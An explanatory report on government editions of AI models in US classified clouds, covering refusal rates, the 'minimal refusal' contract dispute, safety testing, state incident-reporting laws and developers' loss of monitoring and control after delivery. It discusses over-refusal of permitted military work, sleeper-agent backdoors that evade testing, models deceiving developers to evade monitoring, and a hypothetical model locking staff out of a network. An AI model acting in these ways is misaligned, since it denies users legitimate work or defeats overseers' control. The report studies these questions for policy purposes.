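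GPT-5.2 may also have been unusually quick. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide for Microsoft's customers that was current to August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent addition to the Secret and Top Secret clouds when the model was eight months old. Microsoft has also announced three GPT-5.6 models for its unclassified government cloud (*Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*). If the August list was complete, the five-week delay did not become normal.

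The Pentagon wants an even shorter delay. On January 9, 2026, six days before the GPT-5.2 announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to get the latest models to its users within 30 days of public release. GPT-5.2 missed that target by only five days. Hegseth's strategy memo for the Department of War (2026) makes the 30-day schedule a "primary procurement criterion", so a developer or host that cannot meet it may lose business.

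Hegseth argues that AI improves so quickly that troops using a model several months old have an inferior tool, while an adversary may not. In the memo, he openly accepts the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

The memo lists authorizations to operate, and testing and evaluation, among the "blockers" that slow the department. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also promotes reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization. In a speech quoted by Air University, an Air Force institution, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

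Reciprocity can save time by relying on a test someone has already done, whereas with a waiver the test might never happen. The memo does not specify which requirements the board should waive. It also leaves unclear whether the board can waive requirements under ICD 503, which comes from the Director of National Intelligence rather than the department.

Security reviews can still take much longer than 30 days, even on unclassified systems. ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI announced it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the opening. That was a new service rather than a new model inside an existing one. The 30-day target is more realistic where the host already has the hardware, serving software and authorization.

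### The hosting routes compared

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as part of its own cloud service and holds the authorizations for that service. It also has ICD 503 authorization for Azure Machine Learning, which an agency can use to install an open model or build its own. An agency on Microsoft's cloud can therefore use a model other than OpenAI's without moving its data elsewhere.

Amazon offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. Anthropic's government page lists Claude as available in Amazon's Secret region, at IL6, and in its Top Secret regions, and identifies the specially built Gov models as the version for classified work. Anthropic did not name a host when it announced Claude Gov in 2025. The supply-chain-risk designation now keeps Claude out of Defense Department contracts, so the potential customers in those regions are agencies outside the department.

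Claude reached the department's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir supplied the secure software platform and Amazon the cloud, as Fortune (2026) reported. A developer working through an integrator can use already approved environments instead of building its own. Anthropic does the same with its unclassified Claude for Government, which appears in FedRAMP's public listing under Palantir's name because it runs on Palantir's platform. But the agency then depends on three companies, and much of the work of connecting the model to the agency's data is tied to the integrator's software.

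Google supplies Distributed Cloud as hardware and software that an agency can run in its own building with no connection to Google. In April 2025 Google said that the air-gapped version was authorized for Secret and Top Secret work and that Gemini was available on it. An agency that chooses this route has to provide the space, power and physical security that Microsoft or Amazon would otherwise supply.

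Los Alamos ran o3 on Venado, a supercomputer it already operated, so it could move the computer and the model onto a classified network without waiting for a cloud company to build a new region. Few agencies could copy this, because Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025 and Los Alamos replaces its supercomputers every three to five years.

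## How government editions differ in behaviour

Commercial models refuse some requests that are routine in military and intelligence work, so developers have reason to make government editions that refuse less. Anthropic acknowledges doing this with Claude Gov. The Pentagon released an OpenAI contract document describing special models with "minimal refusal rates", then said it had released the wrong version.

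### Why standard models refuse military work

A model receives only text, so it can't check who typed it. A cleared analyst and someone holding a leaked file can paste in the same report marked Secret. A bomb-disposal officer and a bomb-maker can ask the same question about a detonator. Because developers sell to the public, they train their models to decline many such requests, including some from legitimate users.

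The rules for ordinary customers show roughly which topics are sensitive. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from designing weapons or building targeting or fire-control software. It also bars tracking people without their consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example. These bans cover much of a military intelligence officer's job. The consumer version of ChatGPT also declines to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

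How often models refuse depends heavily on the questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for 31 public models and three military ones on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. Rates of deflection, in which a model avoids a question without openly declining, ranged from zero to 21.3%.

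Refusals were rare in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark with questions on rules of engagement and the treatment of detainees. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six questions (1.1%), and the Chinese model Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine (1.7%).

Both results can be right. The 98.2% is the most extreme result among 34 models, and the veterans probably asked for more of the tactical detail that developers restrict. Even in *ARMOR 2025*, the few refusals tended to be on the highest-stakes questions, such as when troops may attack. A soldier asking whether an attack is lawful may therefore get no answer.

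Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or any other government edition from the four developers. The Defense Department does not appear to have published the results of its own tests of Claude.

### Ways to change what a model refuses

A developer can change a model's behaviour by training it further on examples of government work, such as summaries of marked intelligence reports, until it produces similar answers. The change is stored in the model's weights, so it remains after the model is moved across the air gap, whatever software an agency puts around it. Training on one subject can also affect others, so testers need to recheck topics the developer did not mean to change.

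Changing the standing instructions that the software adds to each question is easier than retraining the model. These instructions can state that users hold clearances and that documents with classification markings are normal on the network. Whoever runs the software can rewrite them in minutes without the developer's help. The model may still refuse, because its training determines how much such statements affect its behaviour.

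Many services also use classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers. A user whose request is refused may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a classifier. The operator can loosen a classifier or turn it off without changing the model. Anthropic similarly lets vetted civilian users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

The developer can also write an exception into its usage policy, which changes what the customer may do but not how the model behaves. An agency with permission to analyse foreign intelligence could still find that the model refuses to help, or it could have a model that answers questions its contract forbids. For Claude Gov, Anthropic changed both the model and the permissions.

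### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it did not explain how the models came to refuse less. In March 2026, it sued the government for designating it a supply-chain risk, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". So Claude Gov differs from the commercial product at least partly through further training. Anthropic has not published the training examples or said whether it also relaxed any classifiers.

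The complaint also describes a broader change than the 2025 announcement, in which Anthropic wrote only that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". In the complaint, Anthropic says Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests that the company's civilian rules would prohibit, and gives military operations and threat analysis as examples alongside classified documents.

Anthropic also claims that the models are more skilled with intelligence documents, languages and cybersecurity data. These claims are plausible because Anthropic built the models on feedback from the agencies using them, but it published no scores with the announcement. In Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, praised the models only in general terms, as "safe, reliable, and capable".

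Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, though the results may differ. A model trained to refuse fewer military requests should score differently on a test that counts such refusals, and a reader would need both sets of scores to see how large the change was.

Anthropic's main public account of how Claude should behave, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), may not fully apply to Claude Gov. It covers the company's "mainline, general-access" models and states that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, without naming them. Claude Gov is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic has not published an equivalent document for it.

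### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic first described its exceptions for government in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, when Claude 3 was its current model family. The company said selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorized them to do so. Its examples were work against human traffickers, the detection of secret attempts at influence or sabotage, and early warning of possible military activity. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

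At that time, the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be. The complaint also describes a government addendum that allows analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but it does not mention a safety-level limit.

The current *Usage Policy* gives Anthropic more freedom by letting it sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain government customers' "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's limits and the safeguards are adequate, but the policy lists no uses that such a contract can never permit. The earlier list is therefore evidence of what Anthropic once offered, and a later contract could allow more.

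By early 2026 Anthropic was willing to allow much more. The Defense Department had asked it to drop its usage policy and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it largely agreed, refusing only lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and mass surveillance of Americans.

| Use | Ordinary customers | Government exceptions, Claude 3 period | Anthropic's position in the 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
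| Analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence | Barred | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Design or use of weapons | Barred | Barred | Apparently allowed if lawful, with human oversight of lethal force |
| Disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations | Barred | Barred | Apparently allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | Barred | Barred | Barred |

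The last column needs some caution. It describes an offer that the department rejected, and "largely agreed" could mean there were smaller conditions that Anthropic did not list. Anthropic also had a legal interest in presenting itself as flexible. But the complaint names only the two points as unresolved, so the bans on weapons work and disinformation had probably become negotiable.

OpenAI and Google relaxed their rules for everyone instead of writing exceptions for government customers. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). When OpenAI announced its Pentagon pilot in June 2025, it required all uses to follow its ordinary usage policies. This requirement did not settle how often its models would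 refuse the military's requests, which became the subject of a dispute over a later version of the contract.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published part of a document labelled P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Defense Department. The Intercept had obtained it through a public-records lawsuit. One of OpenAI's required deliverables was headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

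OpenAI was to test and refine these models on "national security problem sets". The document does not explain what the problems were, which requests the models should stop refusing, or how low a "minimal" rate would be.

A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. If the released text is the one OpenAI accepted, the company agreed to supply models that rarely refuse. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny this.

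Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". Evans said the released text was an earlier draft from the Defense Department, which removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

When The Intercept asked whether the document was part of the final agreement, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon initially replied that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the attorney said to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate.

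Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then contacted The Intercept. Tiedeman was not sure what the document was or why the department had released it, but suggested that it might be a draft and blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". Tiedeman promised a full account of the error, offered to look into sharing the correct contract, and then stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department attorney said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

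As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released a corrected document. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

The evidence is mixed on whether the released copy of P00003 is the final version. The Intercept had asked the department for only final, executed documents, not drafts. None of the papers it received was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed this one, then withdrew the confirmation. But both parties to the contract deny agreeing to the phrase. The February 6 signature does not settle the matter, because OpenAI could have signed a P00003 with different wording.

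Evans's denial covers every contract OpenAI has ever signed, while Bliss's covers only active ones and could be true even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained the phrase. Both spokespeople denied that the contract uses those words to require models that refuse less often, but neither denied that OpenAI makes such models for the military.

Public procurement data cannot resolve the question. HigherGov's listing for the OpenAI agreement, *HQ08832590012*, shows that the department extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential award value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, but it does not include the wording of any amendment.

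On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed a later version of the contract that opened the military's classified networks to its models. That version has the same "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" header, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The contract for classified work therefore still includes Mission Models, though the blacked-out text may define them differently or contain no requirement on refusals.

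Even on Evans's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the released file firmly supports the conclusion that it wanted models with minimal refusal rates. The file does not establish whether OpenAI agreed in writing to supply them, and this will remain uncertain until the government releases the executed P00003.

### Arguments for and against fewer refusals

Safeguards that protect the public from misuse can also block lawful military work, such as translating an intercepted conversation about explosives, summarising an enemy's weapon manual or working out where a hostile unit is going. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* argues that troops need accurate answers in "time-critical and dangerous situations", and that closed military models should never refuse. In one of its experiments, removing refusals from a military version of an open OpenAI model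 raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points, while performance on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. These figures show that a model can refuse less without becoming much less capable, but they do not measure how much it would help with an unlawful request.

The Pentagon also argues that it, rather than a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools, according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Military lawyers and commanders answer for whether an operation is lawful. They can see the orders, the intelligence and the rules of engagement, while the model has only the text it is given. On this view, a refusal puts a company's general guess ahead of a decision by people with more information and legal responsibility.

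Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". She also objects to companies making decisions in warfare that should be the state's, including decisions about guardrails. A person can therefore agree with the Pentagon about who should decide and still worry about a model that almost never refuses.

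Refusals matter more in a classified cloud, where the developer no longer receives usage records automatically. A refusal trained into the weights still works there. It might stop a careless user, or at least make someone think again before asking for files on Americans who have no connection to an investigation.

OpenAI's public assurances rely on refusals. Evans told The Intercept that its tools support national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced", such as mass domestic surveillance. If the models behave that way, they still refuse some requests, and it matters which ones. The wording in P00003 does not distinguish a mistaken refusal to summarise a Secret report from a correct refusal to help with an illegal search. A contract could set a target for mistaken refusals and require tests to show that the models still make correct ones.

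Refusals are a fairly weak safeguard against a determined user, who can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking parts. A model also can't easily check whether a court approved a particular act of surveillance. Removing refusals would therefore probably affect careless or casual misuse more than an organised program with senior approval.

A few insiders could check which requests a government edition still refuses. The department tests models before using them, and OpenAI promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. But these people work for the department or the developer, and secrecy rules limit what they can publish. Outside researchers can test only the commercial model, which is a poor guide to an edition whose refusals the developer has deliberately changed.

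## Safety testing and the developers' public reporting

Before an agency uses a government edition, the developer tests it, and the agency and the cloud host may test it again. The Commerce Department separately examines commercial models for national security risks, sometimes in classified facilities. Few of the results become public. State laws now require developers to report serious failures, but a developer can report only the failures it knows about.

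### The developer's own tests

Anthropic said Claude Gov had the same safety testing as its other models but gave no results to support this. The same tests could also miss errors that matter to an intelligence agency. Tests for a public product typically check whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, but an agency also needs to know how often the model mistranslates an intercepted message or invents a detail in a report.

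Soon after the July 2025 contracts, a reporter asked the four developers about their new work for the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An Anthropic official gave no details of tests with or for the department but pointed to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The official also cited public rankings that put Claude first at resisting jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its rules) and avoiding made-up answers.

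The ISO certificate and the rankings are weak evidence about a government edition. The ISO standard covers how a company runs its AI work, so a certificate doesn't show how any one model performs. The rankings are presumably based on commercial versions of Claude, and they may not apply to Claude Gov because Anthropic changed what it refuses.

The official added that Anthropic does not share its model weights. Without the weights, testers cannot retrain a model or examine its inner workings and can only send it questions and read the answers. The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the later court finding that Anthropic gives the model to the department or its main contractor. Anthropic may have meant that a cloud company holds the weights under restrictions and that government testers cannot inspect them.

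### The Pentagon's tests

DefenseScoop also asked the CDAO, the Pentagon office that signed the contracts, whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. A defence official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to answer follow-up questions.

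Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought this was a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, and he used to discuss testing with reporters there without revealing anything sensitive. He thought the office could simply have said that it would work with the companies on testing and red-teaming, in which friendly testers try to make a system fail. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the department their model weights.

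Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that independent checks of a supplier's claims have always been a core requirement for military systems and usually take far longer than the department took to award these contracts. She also judged from public test results that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military work.

The department has a reasonable defence of when it tested. The contracts paid for prototypes, so it could sign first and test before anyone relied on the results. Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts don't need a full assessment, but argues that these did because the department planned to use the models on national security problems. There is also a case for keeping detailed test results secret, since they would show an adversary where a model fails, but that does not explain why the CDAO would not describe its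 testing even in general terms.

Khlaaf also warned that experiments carry their own risks. If an agency fine-tunes a model on secret data, for example, someone not cleared to see that data may be able to extract it through the model's answers. A model can also contain a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An air gap does not protect against this because the behaviour is already in the weights, and ordinary tests may never trigger it.

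Khlaaf's other example applies more to online services. In 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler, which she blamed on a change xAI had made to the model's standing instructions. xAI could not make such a change in an air-gapped cloud by itself, but the software's operator could, so a test result is reliable only for the instructions the testers used.

The best public evidence that the department tests models came later, in the court's account of the department's evaluations of Claude. OpenAI presumably must also give the department some test results under the "Mission Models" section of its contract. Neither the court's account nor the contract gives the models' scores. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any test not required by statute.

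### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, is the main federal tester of frontier models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that they also allow testing after release, and that CAISI has renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

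Developers often give the centre copies of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. NIST (2026) also says the agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. Defence and intelligence staff may therefore learn the results even though the public does not.

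Testing a model in a classified environment is different from testing a classified edition. A secure facility presumably lets evaluators use secret material, such as questions about weapons design that they could not safely type into an ordinary computer, but the model they test can be one that the company is about to sell to the public. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the evaluations cover each model's national security risks and capabilities. None of these accounts mentions tests of Claude Gov or any other edition in the form that agencies use.

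The results should still partly apply to a government edition made by further training, since it has most of the abilities of the model it came from. A copy with its safeguards removed may behave more like the government edition than the public product does, because both refuse fewer requests. But a test of whether a model can help a hacker does not show whether it summarises intelligence reports accurately.

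The centre's independence is now also in question. It has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration wants the military to adopt new models within 30 days of release, so a tester that answers to the White House could be pressured to work quickly or play down a bad result. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

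### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers usually publish a system card with a major commercial model, describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. It is uncertain whether any developer has published one for a government edition. Claude Gov most needs its own card because Anthropic trained it differently from its commercial models, but Anthropic did not mention one in its announcement. A separate card is less necessary for ChatGPT Gov, which uses OpenAI's ordinary models.

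California law may now require something similar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They must publish a "transparency report" when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card with the required contents counts as a transparency report. The law has no general exception for models sold to the government, but a developer that only lends a model to an agency for evaluation does not have to publish a report.

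This could cover a new version of Claude Gov, but Anthropic has some room to decide otherwise because each large developer sets its own criteria for when a model is "substantially modified". A developer may also redact whatever it must to protect national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A report on a government edition could therefore be mostly redacted, but it would still show that the edition exists and that the developer assessed it.

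SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is their plan for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. The framework must apply to the company's frontier models, again with no general exception for government editions. Further training cannot take a model out of the law's scope, because the original training still counts. However, the framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer could comply without assessing how the military uses its model.

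### The duty to report incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

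The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

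A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The public does not see the reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only an anonymized annual summary. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

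New York copied most of these definitions in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, including the exception for lawful federal activity. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

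New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has (New York State Senate, 2026). If an agency urgently asked a developer how to stop a model that had locked staff out of a system, and mentioned that people were hurt, the developer would probably have to report within three days in New York. In California, it could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident.

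California's SB 53 does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, but it covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It might not cover a model trained in California that runs only in a classified data centre in Virginia, for example.

More states may pass similar laws, or Congress may block them. Illinois has also enacted a law covering incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. SB 53 already provides that federal law can displace it.

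### The voluntary federal framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a federal framework for access to models before release. The order does not require anyone to report a failure. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

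The order explicitly does not create a licence requirement. It gives the leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model, so it may want to use the same models it judges for danger.

Officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it contains a promise to report incidents. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers had already criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc"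 in August.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It promises independent audits and strong internal controls, but it is a form of self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An auditor would need a security clearance and the agency's permission to examine a model in a classified cloud.

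| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Developer volunteers a model with strong cyber abilities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None for incidents; access for up to 30 days before release to other partners |
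| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Federal government |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Finished in August 2026, unpublished as of September 10 |
| Government activity and secrecy | Excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk; yields to conflicting federal contracts; allows national security redactions in published documents | Same exclusion and redactions; no contract clause | Classified testing; confidentiality terms for access |

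### A failure the developer never hears of

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a government edition to defend a Top Secret network against intruders. The model mistakes a routine change for an attack, locks the staff out and shuts down communications during an operation. Two people die before anyone regains control. The agency investigates, classifies its findings and does not tell the developer, which receives no usage records from the air-gapped system.

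This probably counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because someone lost control of a model and people died. The exception for lawful federal activity does not change that, because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which the law's wording on loss of control doesn't rely on.

But nobody has to report the incident. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so in this case it would never start, and neither would New York's 72-hour period. The agency and the host have no duty under these laws, because each developer is responsible only for its own models. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but an official who sent in classified details would be committing a crime.

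If the developer did find out, perhaps through an employee with a clearance, its duties under state and federal law would conflict. Both states allow developers to redact the documents they publish, but neither law provides for redactions in incident reports. SB 53's contract clause might not help a developer that supplies its model through an integrator such as Palantir, because the clause mentions only contracts between the government and the developer. Federal secrecy law would override the state reporting duty in any case. The developer could report at most a date and a bare description, if those facts were not classified.

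A more ordinary failure might not be reportable under either law, even if the developer knew every detail. Suppose the model gives the wrong location for a target, an officer approves the strike and 60 civilians die. The number of deaths is high enough to qualify, but a person made the decision, and the model neither evaded control nor helped to make one of the listed kinds of weapon.

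## What the developer can see and control after delivery

A developer may be able to do five things with a model that a customer is using: see the prompts (the questions and files that users give the model) and the answers, receive usage statistics, run classifiers that block requests, change or update the model, and switch it off. A developer can do all five in its ordinary commercial service. Anthropic could do none of them with Claude in the Defense Department's classified systems, according to sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. OpenAI describes a design that gives it more control, but it has not explained how that control works behind an air gap.

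| Power | Ordinary commercial service | Unclassified government cloud | Classified cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing prompts and answers | Yes, within its privacy terms | Depends on the host and the contract | Claude: no. OpenAI: not stated |
| Receiving usage statistics | Yes | Not documented | Claude: the system records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them. OpenAI: not stated |
| Running classifiers that block requests | Yes | The host may run them instead | Claude: no. OpenAI: says it runs and updates classifiers |
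| Changing or updating the model | Yes, at will | New versions arrive through the host, sometimes after a separate approval | Claude: only if the government and the host approve. OpenAI: not stated |
| Switching it off | Yes | The agency can; the developer's own power is not documented | Claude: no. OpenAI: can end the contract, but has described no technical switch |

The middle column has the least evidence behind it. For example, OpenAI promised that data from GenAI.mil would stay in the government environment, but OpenAI staff may or may not be able to read it there.

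### Prompts and usage statistics

In a declaration filed in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated that the company cannot see the prompts or other data that military users enter into Claude, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*.

Statistics would reveal less than prompts but could still be useful. If the weekly count of questions about tracking individuals suddenly tripled, Anthropic would have a reason to ask why, even without seeing any of the questions.

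Claude Gov has a monitoring program that records a risk score for prompts, according to an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The ruling does not specify who can, or whether anyone reads them.

Without records, Anthropic depends on what people tell it. During one military operation, an Anthropic executive discussed Claude's use with a company that supplies the department with operational software. Under Secretary Emil Michael took the executive's comments as questioning whether the use was proper and cited them as a reason to call Anthropic a security risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

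The court record does not show what the executive asked. The executive may have asked whether Claude was reliable enough for the task, which a supplier has good reason to ask. A developer without logs can learn how a customer uses its model only by asking, and the customer may treat the question as interference.

### Blocking requests

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene while it is happening. Claude Gov's monitoring program can't intervene, so the model answers as it otherwise would even when the program gives a prompt the highest possible risk score.

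Refusals trained into Claude keep working after delivery, but Anthropic has to supply a new model to add a refusal when it learns of a new kind of misuse, or to remove one that obstructs lawful work.

Fixing a mistaken refusal is easier when the work is unclassified. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic found out, it worked with the government and its partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. An analyst on a Top Secret network couldn't simply send Anthropic the refused prompt, so the company might have only a general complaint to work from.

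### Changing the model and switching it off

A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change or degrade on its own. Anthropic can offer a replacement, but Ramasamy stated that any update needs approval from the government and its cloud provider, which was Amazon Web Services.

He also denied that Anthropic keeps "any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and said its staff cannot log into a military system to alter or disable a model during an operation. Newsday reports that the company repeated the point in an April filing to a federal appeals court, written partly to answer the judges' questions.

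The government can cut off a model itself, and can do it quickly on an unclassified service. On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration announced that it would immediately suspend all of the company's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day. Removal from the classified systems, where Claude was part of other software, took about seven months.

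A developer that can't switch off a model after delivery can still refuse to supply new versions or help with the old one. Refusing was risky for Anthropic because the government had ways to keep it working, at least for a while. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models without restrictions. Shortly afterward, Trump gave the department six months to phase out Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

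### The government's claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude

The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic had too much control. Michael made this case in a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026. The memo was the only risk analysis behind the supply-chain-risk designation that the California court reviewed. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed that the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors.

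Michael repeated the claim in a March 17 court declaration, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic filed Ramasamy's denial three days later. In his next declaration, on March 24, Michael dropped the claim of a mid-operation shutdown and discussed only the risk in model updates.

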